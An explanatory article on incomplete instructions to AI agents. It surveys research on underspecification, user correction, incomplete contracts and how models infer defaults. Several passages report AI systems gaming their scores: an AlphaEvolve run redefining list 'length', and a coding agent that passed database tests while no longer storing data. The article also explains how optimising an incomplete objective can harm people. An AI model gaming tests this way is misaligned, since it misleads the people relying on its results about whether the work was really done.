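# Incomplete instructions for AI agents, and how users correct agents over time

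## What it means for an agent's instructions to be incomplete

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a computer's command line, to carry out tasks with many steps on someone's behalf. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves out much of what they want. Researchers call this underspecification. The agent fills the gaps with guesses. Many are right, but the user may discover a wrong one only days or weeks later, when they look for a message or a file and find that the agent has moved it. Users and application developers repair the omissions over time by rewording instructions, changing permissions and correcting the agent after mistakes. This is a form of tuning, although it doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

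### An example

Suppose a user connects an agent to a mail account and types: "Clean up my inbox." An assistant who had worked for this person for years might need no more than that. An agent on its first day has at least twelve questions to settle:

- Should it archive old messages, delete them, or only sort them into folders?
- If it deletes, should messages go to the trash, where the user can get them back, or disappear for good?
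- Does "inbox" mean the one folder of that name, or also the subfolders and the spam?
- The user has a work account and a private one. Which?
- Some of the mail belongs to a shared team address. Is it the user's to tidy?
- How old does a message have to be before it counts as clutter?
- Do unread messages count?
- Should the agent unsubscribe from newsletters or just file them?
- Should it answer messages that have waited too long for a reply?
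- Do receipts, tickets and contracts stay where they are?
- May it set up filters that will sort future mail as well?
- When is it finished: at zero messages, or when the user can find things again?

Two careful assistants could answer these questions differently, and both could claim to have done the job. Some mistakes are also more serious than others. A user can move a misfiled newsletter with a few clicks, but nobody can take back a reply once a client has read it.

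### The parts of an agent and the people who instruct it

The model only produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which name a tool and its arguments, such as an "archive" command with a message number. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs each tool call, adds the result to what the model reads next, and asks the user for approval when its settings require it. In the inbox case, the model might call a search tool, read forty subject lines, archive ten messages, search again, and so on until it writes a closing report.

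The harness also selects which stored notes and how much of the earlier conversation the model reads, so it too affects the guesses. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran each of five models in each of four harnesses and found that the same change of harness could raise one model's success rate and lower another's. An agent's default behaviour, meaning what it does where the instruction leaves a point open, therefore depends on the combination of model and harness.

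The model's developer, application developers and users each write part of an agent's specification, which is everything anyone has told it about what to do and what to avoid. OpenAI, for example, publishes the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, application developers direct their products within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. OpenAI calls this arrangement a chain of command in *our approach to the model spec*.

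The application's builder writes the system prompt, which the model reads before the user's first message. In a mail product, the system prompt might describe the agent's role and forbid it from sending anything without confirmation. The user then adds a request and perhaps some standing instructions, which are rules in a file, a setting or a memory that apply to every relevant later task, such as "never archive mail from my landlord". Builders write standing instructions too, and *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the system prompt among them.

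These layers together still do not cover every message in the mailbox. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the October 2026 revision was made partly because models need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address.

### Defining the gap

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as "the omission of essential requirements in a prompt", which leaves several valid but mutually inconsistent behaviours possible. Under this definition, an open choice counts as underspecification only if the user has a requirement about it. The inbox request leaves open both the order in which the agent reads the messages and whether it deletes them, but users have requirements only about the deletion.

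Yang and colleagues give the example of a travel adviser whose developer has specified its task and friendly tone but has not thought about visas. A visa reminder matters only for trips abroad, so a developer who tests the product on a few domestic trips will not notice that it is missing. Developers also overlook requirements that agents rarely violate, or whose violations are hard to recognise. Yang and colleagues' experiments show that models often fill such gaps, but unreliably. They consider the problem less serious for end users than for developers, because a one-off prompt succeeds as soon as one response satisfies the person who wrote it. This reasoning applies much less well to agents than to chatbots. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but a deleted record or a submitted form has consequences that persist whatever the agent does next, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026)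 point out in *Designing for Doubt*.

Some authors distinguish underspecification from ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a request ambiguous if it has more than one reading, and underspecified if it poses a clear problem but leaves out information needed to solve it. Ambiguity is easier to spot because the wording itself allows the competing readings. In the request to "clean up", for example, the verb is visibly vague, but nothing points to the lease agreement that the user must keep. Yang and colleagues' definition covers both cases. Agents can miss ambiguity too. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five test cases built on verbs such as "finalize", which can mean to save a document or to send it, and no model pointed out the ambiguity to the user in any of them.

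Whether a request is complete also depends on its context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and the available context together do not determine the intended sequence of actions. The same four-word request can therefore be incomplete on the first day and adequate a year later, once the agent has a file of rules and a record of earlier clean-ups.

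Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, give a formal version for agents that work under an organisation's written rules. A policy is a function. It takes a state of the environment, σ (the records, the conversation so far, the system's settings), and an action, a (one tool call with its arguments), and returns either "permit" or "deny". The specified policy is what the documents and prompts amount to. The required policy is what the organisation actually needs. The gap is the set of state-action pairs on which the two disagree:

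Gap = { (σ, a) : specified(σ, a) ≠ required(σ, a) }

If the gap is empty, the specification is complete, and an agent that follows it to the letter will act correctly. Suppose the user has improved the request to "Archive only what is older than two weeks." One state contains a three-week-old message with the boarding pass for tomorrow's flight. The rule permits the agent to archive it, but the user would not want this, so this pair is in the gap. Another state contains two hundred automatic alerts from yesterday. The rule forbids archiving them, but the user would be happy to have them archived, so that pair is also in the gap.

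Choi and colleagues took their cases from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Two of the airline's rules are too strict. One allows refunds under travel insurance for health or weather reasons, while the benchmark's answer key also allows them for other unforeseen circumstances. The other makes compensation for a delay depend on whether the customer wants to change or cancel the flight, although the two are unrelated. By contrast, the instruction "Clean up my inbox" is too loose because it doesn't forbid anything.

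The definition distinguishes two failures that look the same from outside. In an execution failure, the agent breaks the written rule. In what Choi and colleagues call an alignment failure, the agent follows the written rule but still does the wrong thing. A more capable model may fix execution failures, but following the rule more closely won't fix an alignment failure. Somebody has to change the rule or how the agent interprets it, which is what the paper's proposed memory system is meant to do.

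The formalism is a simplification for a private user. It has no value for "unspecified", so where the text gives no answer, the model has to supply one through interpretation. It also cannot rank permitted actions, though a user may allow both archiving and sorting into folders yet much prefer one. Finally, it assumes that a required policy exists. This is true of a benchmark with an answer key, but the owner of a mailbox may have no opinion about old newsletters until they are gone.

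### Facts, permissions and preferences

The twelve questions about the inbox need different remedies. Some are about facts, such as whether a message contains a ticket for a future date, and the agent can look these up. Some are about permission, such as whether the agent may write to other people in the user's name. Others are about preference, where either choice is acceptable but the user likes one better.

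Facts may be the most common kind of missing information. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench and found that 89.1% of the missing information was in the environment and 10.9% was with the user. In their example, a customer wants a later flight. One agent asks her for a ticket number that it could have looked up. Another looks up everything but never asks what "later" means to her, and books the wrong flight. The percentages probably do not apply to a private mailbox, because an airline keeps databases and written policies that a private person lacks. Li and colleagues also count policy constraints as facts about the environment. That works when someone has written the permission down, but an agent cannot look up a permission that exists only in the user's head.

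When an agent is missing permission for a step, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that it prepare the step, state exactly what it will do and what will change, and wait for explicit approval. This applies to any binding commitment or high-impact change that the user has not clearly approved. They want the operator's policy to specify which tools make such commitments or changes, because a model that judges from the wording of a request can mistake a risky action for a routine one.

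*iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, divides missing details into those that an agent can infer from the user's past activity and those that it can only ask about. If a user has archived newsletters for two years, the agent has good evidence that it should archive the next one. But it would have to ask to learn that the user is cleaning up this week because a colleague will take over the account on Friday.

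Some experimental evidence suggests that different gaps cause different problems. Huang and colleagues wrote 48 tasks in a complete version and six incomplete ones, with either the goal, the context or the constraints made vague or removed. They classify gaps by what is missing from the text rather than by who can supply it, but their context roughly corresponds to facts and their constraints to permissions. Unclear goals lowered the rate of finished tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context made agents use about 66,600 more tokens (the units of text that models process) per run, with no gain in success. Unclear constraints lowered the completion rate by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73 points. The graders applied the full set of constraints even where the request had dropped them, so the fall in compliance reflects agents' failure to guess rules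 that nobody had clearly stated, not defiance. Still, the result suggests why a missing permission is the easiest gap for a user to overlook, since agents finish the task almost as often without it.

A single action can depend on several unsettled assumptions. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", which assumes there is only one, when the search tool returns two. By their standard, an agent may act only if, for each assumption, the agent has seen that it holds, the user has settled it by answering a question, or the agent has told the user about it while the action can still be undone. The standard also covers users who are mistaken, such as someone who asks an agent to delete a folder because "it is empty" when the record shows one item inside.

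### The tuning cycle

The same sequence repeats as a user keeps working with an agent. The user gives an instruction, and the agent guesses at what is missing and acts. The user may then notice something unwanted and correct it. That correction either carries over to later tasks or is lost.

How the agent handles its guess affects how soon the user can correct it. *AgentHabit* (2026) lists five responses to missing information: the agent asks and waits, does the work while asking, proceeds and flags its assumptions, proceeds as if the assumptions were established, or drops the affected part without telling the user. If the agent reports "I archived 412 messages, including 9 receipts, because they were older than a month", the user can object the same evening, but if it reports only "Your inbox is clean", the user won't find out about the receipts until the tax return is due. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian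 similarly complain that agents typically proceed without recording what they did not know.

Suppose the user does notice and writes, "Leave receipts alone." The correction is now in the current session, but unless the user, the model or the harness also stores it somewhere else, the next session starts without it and the receipts disappear again. Storing it also raises the question of how to classify it. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a design for agent memory, separates preferences about choices made for the user, rules for future occasions, and permissions, among other things. "Leave receipts alone" could be any of these, and it could also have applied only to that evening.

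### Alignment as a continuing interaction

Much technical work treats alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, as something developers do to a model before release. The tuning cycle fits better with a view from human-computer interaction research. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) note that users of older software chose each operation themselves, while users of AI describe an outcome and leave the operations to the system. They describe three kinds of alignment, one for each step of the exchange. Specification alignment is agreement between the user and the system on what to do. For example, a coding assistant given the request "Write a TODO app" might first describe the app it intends to build, including the programming language and features. Process alignment concerns how the system does the work, such as which libraries it uses,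 and how far the user can see and steer that. Evaluation alignment means that the user can check and understand the result.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that testing only a model's answers can miss all of these, because a model may give correct answers and still leave its users with no way to check them.

Terry and colleagues describe only the basic cycle of input, execution and assessment. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) extends that cycle over time. The name stands for specification, process, evaluation, adaptation and recalibration, and the last two are Long and Chilton's additions. *SPEAR* is a position paper from October 2026 that reports no experiment, and its running example of a traveller booking a conference flight is invented. It offers a vocabulary and a set of design proposals whose benefits have yet to be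 measured. Long and Chilton accept that training before release is necessary, but they argue for going further because users often do not know exactly what they want until they see what the system produces. The formal definition of a gap assumes that users already know.

Adaptation covers what an agent should keep from past interactions and what it should discard. The traveller remarks that a more distant airport is fine "if it saves at least $100". An agent that stores this remark may apply it to every later trip, even when a short journey to the airport matters more, and each time the traveller accepts out of convenience, the default is reinforced. A payment card that the traveller allowed once as a stopgap can become a default in the same way. Long and Chilton therefore want users to be able to edit stored preferences and permissions, and agents to ask occasionally whether an old rule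 should still apply.

Recalibration concerns the human side. After several good bookings, the traveller reads only the summary, lets the agent book anything under $400 without asking, and assumes that it will remember the airport rule. Long and Chilton count such changes as alignment only if the traveller's expectations match what the agent can do. Someone who relies on a memory that the agent lacks has adapted in the wrong direction. For that case, they suggest a plain notice at the time of booking that the airport preference applies to this trip only and that the agent has not saved it.

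## How people state what they want, and why they leave things out

### Briefing a colleague and briefing an AI

People write instructions for a long project differently when they are handing it to a machine rather than a person. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 engineers, researchers and designers at their own institution to imagine managing a team that was about to get a new member. Each participant picked a project that would take a few months, such as a script-writing assistant or a major home renovation, and wrote two briefs for it, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system running the latest models. They had twenty minutes for each brief, and the order varied between participants. They then explained their choices in an interview.

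Participants' briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, and their briefs for a human colleague averaged 175. Both kinds covered motivation, goals, milestones and open questions, but the briefs for colleagues gave a direction and let the colleague decide how to proceed, while the briefs for the AI prescribed the steps. All 16 participants specified the AI's outputs in detail, eight told it which sources to use, and seven wrote rules for when it had to stop and report. The participant with the renovation listed the city's building and planning departments for the AI. He would have left them out for a person, explaining, "I hired them because they know where to go."

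Participants expected an AI to follow the brief literally. One worried that an agent told to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated system that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would have picked something simple. He trusted a human to "reverse engineer the unspoken and probably unexplored... fractal of additional requirements". Participants put the extra words in their AI briefs where they thought the agent's judgment would fail, so those words reflect what people believe about agents as well as what they want from them.

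Participants felt that their briefs were complete, but no agent carried them out to test this. A few hundred words for several months of work must leave a lot unspecified. The participants were also experienced users at a large technology company, and they had the models of 2025 in mind. Petridis and colleagues expect some of the step-by-step instructions to become unnecessary as models get better at inferring intent.

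### What people type in practice

Everyday requests to coding agents usually contain little detail. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their coding-agent logs. For *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) used an earlier, smaller version of that collection. They took the opening request of each session, kept the 718 that a person had written and that asked for programming work, and had a language model classify the information in them. In 88% of these requests, the user named the bug to fix or the feature to build and added little or nothing else. Only about 5% described the correct behaviour or explained why the user wanted the feature.

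Kim and colleagues then gave seven models the same programming tasks with different pieces of information included. Stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate on bug fixes by 8 percentage points, and explaining the motivation for a feature raised it by up to 7. Including steps to reproduce the bug or details of the software environment made no measurable difference. This is probably because agents can often work those out from the code, but can't work out from it what the program should do. If so, users most often leave out the information that agents are least able to find themselves.

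These were only the opening requests in longer conversations. Baumann and colleagues had a language model classify each session by the user's behavior. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. "Vague requesters" left decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" switched goals midway. Across all sessions, users objected to the agent's output or interrupted it in half of the turns. Users therefore give much of the specification late, through these corrections. This works tolerably well when the agent reports back within minutes. The participants who wrote 346 words were planning for an agent that would work alone for much longer, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

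### Four causes of omission

Sometimes the user did not foresee the case. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a University of California, Berkeley paper with Ion Stoica as senior author, mentions a storage management agent that has learned how to delete files. Nobody has told it whether those files should stay deleted after someone restores an old backup. Whoever wrote the deletion rule was not thinking about backups, which belong to a different part of the job.

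People leave out other details because writing them down takes too much work. The owner of a mailbox could write down how to treat receipts from each of forty shops, but that would take longer than sorting the receipts by hand. Reusable notes reduce this effort. *Codified Context* (2026) covers 283 sessions on a software project whose agents load stored background knowledge before they start. More than 80% of the human prompts had 100 words or fewer, which is consistent with the notes replacing much of the explanation, but there was no comparison without them. Building the notes took 4.3% of the substantive prompts.

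People also leave out what seems obvious. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a mailbox will not add that it must leave the text of the messages unchanged. Krentsel and colleagues point out that people can often judge a specific behaviour more easily than they can state the general rule behind it, so an obvious requirement may stay unwritten until an agent violates it.

Sometimes people leave out a requirement because they don't yet know they want it. In another of Krentsel and colleagues' examples, a manager realises that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has issued its first four-figure refund. One of Petridis and colleagues' participants said that people often don't "necessarily have a clear picture" of what they want when a project begins. In such cases, a more careful brief would not have helped, nor would a question from the agent if the user had no answer. People's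 standards may also change as they see more results.

### Forming an intention by experiment

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied users who worked out what to ask for as they went. The researchers gave 11 university mathematicians three months of access to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that rewrites a program thousands of times to find versions that score better. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scoring function. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments on their own research problems. The researchers studied the logs and messages and interviewed the participants.

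In one study, users discovered and refined their goals by running an AI system and looking at the results, a process termed intentmaking. One participant "deliberately didn't spend too long trying to think about what I wanted", because it seemed easier to see what the system guessed and then correct it. Users typically began with short runs, which they stopped and modified, and ended with runs of several days.

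In one example of the refining, a mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat slices) as possible. AlphaEvolve made no progress because near misses earned no credit. The mathematician considered giving a partial score for cutting most of the edges, but objected that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A member of the development team then suggested a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could explore incomplete solutions but still rank complete ones first. Users also had to close loopholes. In one experiment, the system raised its score by creating a new kind of list that defined "length" differently.

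The study gives stronger evidence that people learn how to state a goal by experimenting than that they discover the goal itself this way. The in-house experts whom Bäuerle and colleagues observed before the main study usually had a clear mathematical objective from the start, but struggled to turn it into a problem statement and a score that the system would not misread. The mathematicians could also experiment freely because they had no strict limits on computing costs and could discard a failed run. A user can't experiment as freely with an agent that answers real clients.

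### The arithmetic of the long tail

Even a user who would know what to do in every single case faces a great many cases. Many situations are each rare but together common, and this is called the long tail. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a task has 200 unusual situations, that each arises in 1 run out of 500, and that they arise independently. The expected number of different situations that the user has met after n runs is

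200 × (1 − (1 − 1/500)^n)

After 100 runs this gives 200 × (1 − 0.819), or about 36. After 1,000 runs it gives 200 × (1 − 0.135), or about 173.

About a third of all runs contain at least one of the 200 situations, so surprises are common from the start. Yet each particular situation takes a long time to appear. If the agent runs once a day, the user has met fewer than a fifth of them after three months. After 1,000 runs, or nearly three years, 27 situations have still not occurred, and roughly one run in 19 brings something new. A user who wrote a separate rule after each surprise would by then have 173 rules. Real situations differ in frequency and tend to occur together, and some will be much rarer than 1 in 500 and take even longer to appear.

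### Incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists know the same problem from agreements between people. A complete contract would settle what each side must do, and what it gets, in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain that such contracts are routinely impossible because the parties can't think of every situation, working out and drafting the terms takes time and money, and some conditions are too hard to describe clearly or prove to a court. A contract may even look complete and still miss what both sides meant. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas turn out to be rotten.

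Parties to a contract also leave terms open on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. A user who gives an agent a rough instruction and means to correct it along the way does much the same.

Contracts between people work despite their gaps because the surrounding society fills them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for moving them. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human mover on the same terms walks around the vase. Her contract contains implied terms that a court could enforce, and she knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she breaks the vase. She would probably also feel ashamed. The same norms protect her from unreasonable demands, such as having to finish the job after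 the client has locked her out, so both sides can accept an incomplete contract.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought in 2018 that researchers would have to build AI agents a substitute for people's knowledge of social norms. An agent would need to predict which actions a community would condemn and count that against those actions. They did not think developers could program in a list of norms, because the right action depends so much on the setting. For example, if a robot breaks a vase while carrying boxes of equipment for trauma patients, nobody will mind, unless the patients regard the vase as sacred.

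Language models learn many norms from human writing, so they get some of the help that norms give people. But an agent may know a norm and still not apply it in the middle of a task. When Huang and colleagues left the constraints out of their requests, agents broke them in about 95% of runs. In the configuration the researchers examined most closely, the most common problem was exposing sensitive data, which a careful employee would try to avoid even without a written rule. General norms could not have supplied every missing constraint, though, because some rules are specific to one organisation.

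Courts and sanctions help less with AI agents than with human contractors. An agent can't pay damages or lose its standing in a trade, and no court settles disputes between a user and an agent over what a brief implied. In practice the user decides what it implied, usually after the agent has acted. But a human contractor has their own interests and may exploit a gap in the brief, whereas developers intend an agent to share its user's goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that this advantage shrinks when the stated objective differs from the real one, because the agent can then do well on the stated objective while leaving the user worse off.

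Economists have studied contracts that reward only what is easy to measure. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, teachers who are paid by their students' test scores focus more on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so the school may do better to pay them a fixed salary.

### When an incomplete objective does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical account of this effect. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can state only J of them, where J is smaller than L. An agent then works to increase the stated attributes. The main result depends on several assumptions:

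- The person always prefers more of every attribute.
- Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.
- The agent's objective rises with each stated attribute, ignores all the others and never changes.
- The agent keeps optimising towards the highest score it can reach.
- Extreme trade-offs are bad for the person. This holds, for example, if each attribute becomes less valuable or more expensive the more of it there is.
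- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

Under these assumptions, the agent eventually makes the person worse off than at the start. The person's well-being will drop below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens whichever attributes the person states and whichever optimisation method the agent uses. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

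Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is the sum A + B + C + D. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers may add up to no more than 100. The designers state only A and B. Suppose that the system starts with little revenue and engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being:

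| Stage | A | B | C | D | Stated score (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The stated score rises throughout. True utility also rises at first, because A and B were scarce, so anyone checking the system at that stage would be pleased with it. Then the losses overtake the gains. Between the last two rows, the agent gives up all remaining diversity and well-being to raise its score by 0.14. The damage stops there only because pushing C or D below zero would free no more resources in this example. The theorem's unlimited losses require an attribute that can fall much further.

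One remedy is to forbid the agent to change anything the person has not mentioned, so that every increase in the score is a real improvement. In the example, though, the agent could then do nothing, because keeping C and D at 7 leaves no resources for raising A and B. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also note that it is hard to make an agent preserve a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to update the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. In the example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for A and B and about 0.07 for C and D, so the designers are right to state A and B. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop the agent. If it runs past that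 point, C and D become the most sensitive, and the designers should state those instead.

This works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The agent must also waste nothing, meaning it lowers an attribute the user left out only to raise one the user stated. If the agent might be wasteful, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

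The two remedies work best together. The designers can first state A and C and make the agent hold B and D fixed. The agent moves A and C to 5, and true utility rises from 16 to 18. The designers then state B and D and make the agent hold A and C fixed, which raises true utility to 20, the maximum possible.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this work among proposals to limit how hard a system optimises. The theorem is less relevant to an agent that tidies a mailbox once and stops, because that agent doesn't optimise anything to an extreme and has some information about what people usually want. The theorem's assumptions fit better when an agent repeatedly revises its work against the same score.

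### The requirement gap and the model gap

Coding agents often work this way, changing a program until it passes a set of tests. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that stores and retrieves each piece of data by name. The agent's version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The values in the test followed a predictable pattern, so the program kept only the number that generated the pattern and recalculated each value when the test requested it.

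Krentsel and colleagues see two gaps here. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written that the database must keep whatever values its users supply. Few people would think to, and Krentsel and colleagues add "certainly we didn't!" The model gap is the difference between the conditions a test assumes and the conditions of real use. ("Model" here means a picture of the environment, not a language model.) The test used predictable values, while real users store all sorts of things. Fixing either the test data or the written requirements would not have fixed the other.

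The mismatch that Choi and colleagues define between specified and required policy is a requirement gap. A model gap can help explain why nobody notices a requirement gap. For example, the developer of the travel adviser tested it only on domestic trips and so never noticed that the visa reminder was missing.

According to Krentsel and colleagues, nobody can generally certify that either the requirement gap or the model gap is closed in an open and changing world. To close the requirement gap, people would have to judge every relevant thing the system might do, including cases they have not imagined and cases they will change their minds about. A program that predicts their judgments could match all the past ones and still get the next one wrong. A more detailed description of the environment does not prove that the model gap is closed, because nobody can tell from the description alone what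 it leaves out.

Small closed problems are an exception. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, an engineer can state the correct output exactly and check every possible input, though these checks don't cover its power consumption. For everything else, Krentsel and colleagues recommend narrowing the gaps with human judgment and evidence from use. They expect little from extra AI reviewers that read the same incomplete requirements and run the same tests.

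Lorica (2026) observes in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that carefully written test requests may not show how an agent handles vague ones. Kim and colleagues' findings support this. They found that 88% of real requests contained little beyond the problem, but only 7% of the tasks in two widely used coding benchmarks were that sparse. When they rewrote benchmark tasks to resemble what users type, all seven models did worse, by 6.4 percentage points on average.

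## How a model guesses what was left unsaid

The seven models performed only slightly worse on these sparse requests, so they evidently supplied many of the missing details themselves. Where they get those details affects which ones a user can safely leave out.

### Where default behaviour comes from

A model's guesses start with human writing. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Much of that text shows how people handle ordinary requests, including office letters, manuals, and forum threads about files deleted by mistake. A model can learn from it that people who tidy a mailbox usually keep their tax receipts. The collection also contains careless work and contradictory customs, and it lacks personal details about a particular user, such as who their landlord is.

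In the second stage, post-training, developers reward the kinds of answer they prefer, so the model produces more of them. Habits that suit nearly everyone become defaults at this stage. Yang and colleagues think this is why models often open with a short summary or avoid special characters without being asked. Post-training can also make a written rule unnecessary. In its guidance, OpenAI once told models to show their work before answering a hard calculation. Newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

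Developers' written guidance also shapes models mostly through training. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for human readers, then trains its models towards the behaviour it describes and tests them against it. A user who reads the Spec therefore learns what OpenAI is aiming for, which may differ from what the current model does.

The last source of a model's guesses is its reasoning at the time of the request. Many models write intermediate text before they answer or call a tool, and can use it to work out what the user probably meant. Yang and colleagues tested three models, including one that reasons this way, OpenAI's o3-mini. Of the requirements left out of the prompt, o3-mini met 44.7% almost every time, compared with an average of 41.1% across all three models. They tentatively attribute o3-mini's higher score to its reasoning, but it also differed from the other two models in other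 ways.

### One request, step by step

Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, introduces the October 2026 version of the Model Spec with a case it covers. A user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. She has confided in another conversation that she is pregnant. The model should leave the pregnancy out of the message, even though she didn't ask it to keep that secret.

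Suppose, to fill in the details, that an agent can read this user's calendar and mail, that the team has booked a sushi bar, and that the user types: "Ask the team if we can go somewhere else on Friday." A model that reasons well might go through these steps:

1. **The wording.** The user wants a message to the team that proposes another restaurant. A one-line note with no suggestion in it would satisfy the words.
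2. **The purpose.** The stored note about the pregnancy and the booking at a sushi bar together suggest that she wants to avoid raw fish. A place with cooked food would solve the problem, and another sushi bar would not.
3. **The facts.** "The team" could mean the department or the six people invited on Friday. The calendar entry lists the six, so the agent can look this up without asking.
4. **The unstated limit.** Polite messages of this kind usually give a reason, and the agent knows the probable one. But people generally choose for themselves when to tell colleagues about a pregnancy, and she mentioned it in private. The agent leaves it out.
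5. **The substitute.** An invented reason, such as a kitchen fire at the sushi bar, would put a lie in the user's mouth. The message can simply ask whether everyone would be happy with the Italian place round the corner.
6. **The action.** "Ask the team" probably authorises sending. Still, nobody can recall a message that six people have read, and showing the user a draft costs her a few seconds. The agent shows the draft and mentions that it gives no reason for the change.

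A given model may not take all of these steps. The second depends on whether the harness has loaded the note about the pregnancy. If it hasn't, the agent may well propose a different sushi bar. If it has, the agent may rely on the note too much and steer the user away from sushi two years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the new guidance on this point, which is that the model should adjust to what it knows about the user but shouldn't overgeneralise from it, let it override the details of the request, or give away private information. If the user asks for a table at a particular sushi bar, the agent should book that table.

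A mistake at the second step would also do much less harm than one at the fourth. If the user wanted a cheaper restaurant, she can rewrite one line of the draft, but she can't take back the news that she is pregnant once the agent has told six colleagues.

### The developers' guidance on gaps

OpenAI divides the Model Spec's instructions into hard rules and defaults. Users and application developers can't override the hard rules, most of which are prohibitions, for instance on contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. Defaults are what OpenAI calls the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Some defaults can change in response to hints, so a user who writes in short, casual sentences can get short, casual replies without asking. Others, such as truthfulness and objectivity, change only on an explicit instruction, so that they don't "quietly drift based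 on vibes".

The October revision keeps this structure. Newsroom America reports that a user may ask for a one-sided argument, but the model should not assume that the user wants one merely because it would be welcome. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules, leaving style to people's preferences, and added a subsection on how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to infer what someone wants.

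OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while controlling side effects. The Spec offers considerations to balance rather than a fixed procedure. An agent should avoid irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal, prefer what the user can undo, and spare the user bad surprises, but also finish the job quickly and well. If a user says "Clean up my inbox", these considerations favour archiving over deleting, since both tidy the inbox but only archiving is easy to reverse. They help less in deciding whether to answer an overdue message, because either choice can harm the user.

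According to Mowshowitz, the new version of the Spec discusses at length why a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible readings if it can. It should check with the user if it expects that they might not endorse the request on reflection. In one of the Spec's examples, a user may regret an angry email. The model can point this out and help them reconsider, but it may not treat its prediction that they will change their mind as their decision.

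In the revision, OpenAI moved the general principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which nobody outside the company can override, to a level that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets this, although according to the AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference. A root-level rule now requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. For example, an agent that finds a mailbox full of implausible names should not conclude that deleting the messages is harmless.

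Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader how to handle hard cases. This matters especially for incomplete instructions, because the general principles already cover the easy gaps and an example is most useful where two principles conflict.

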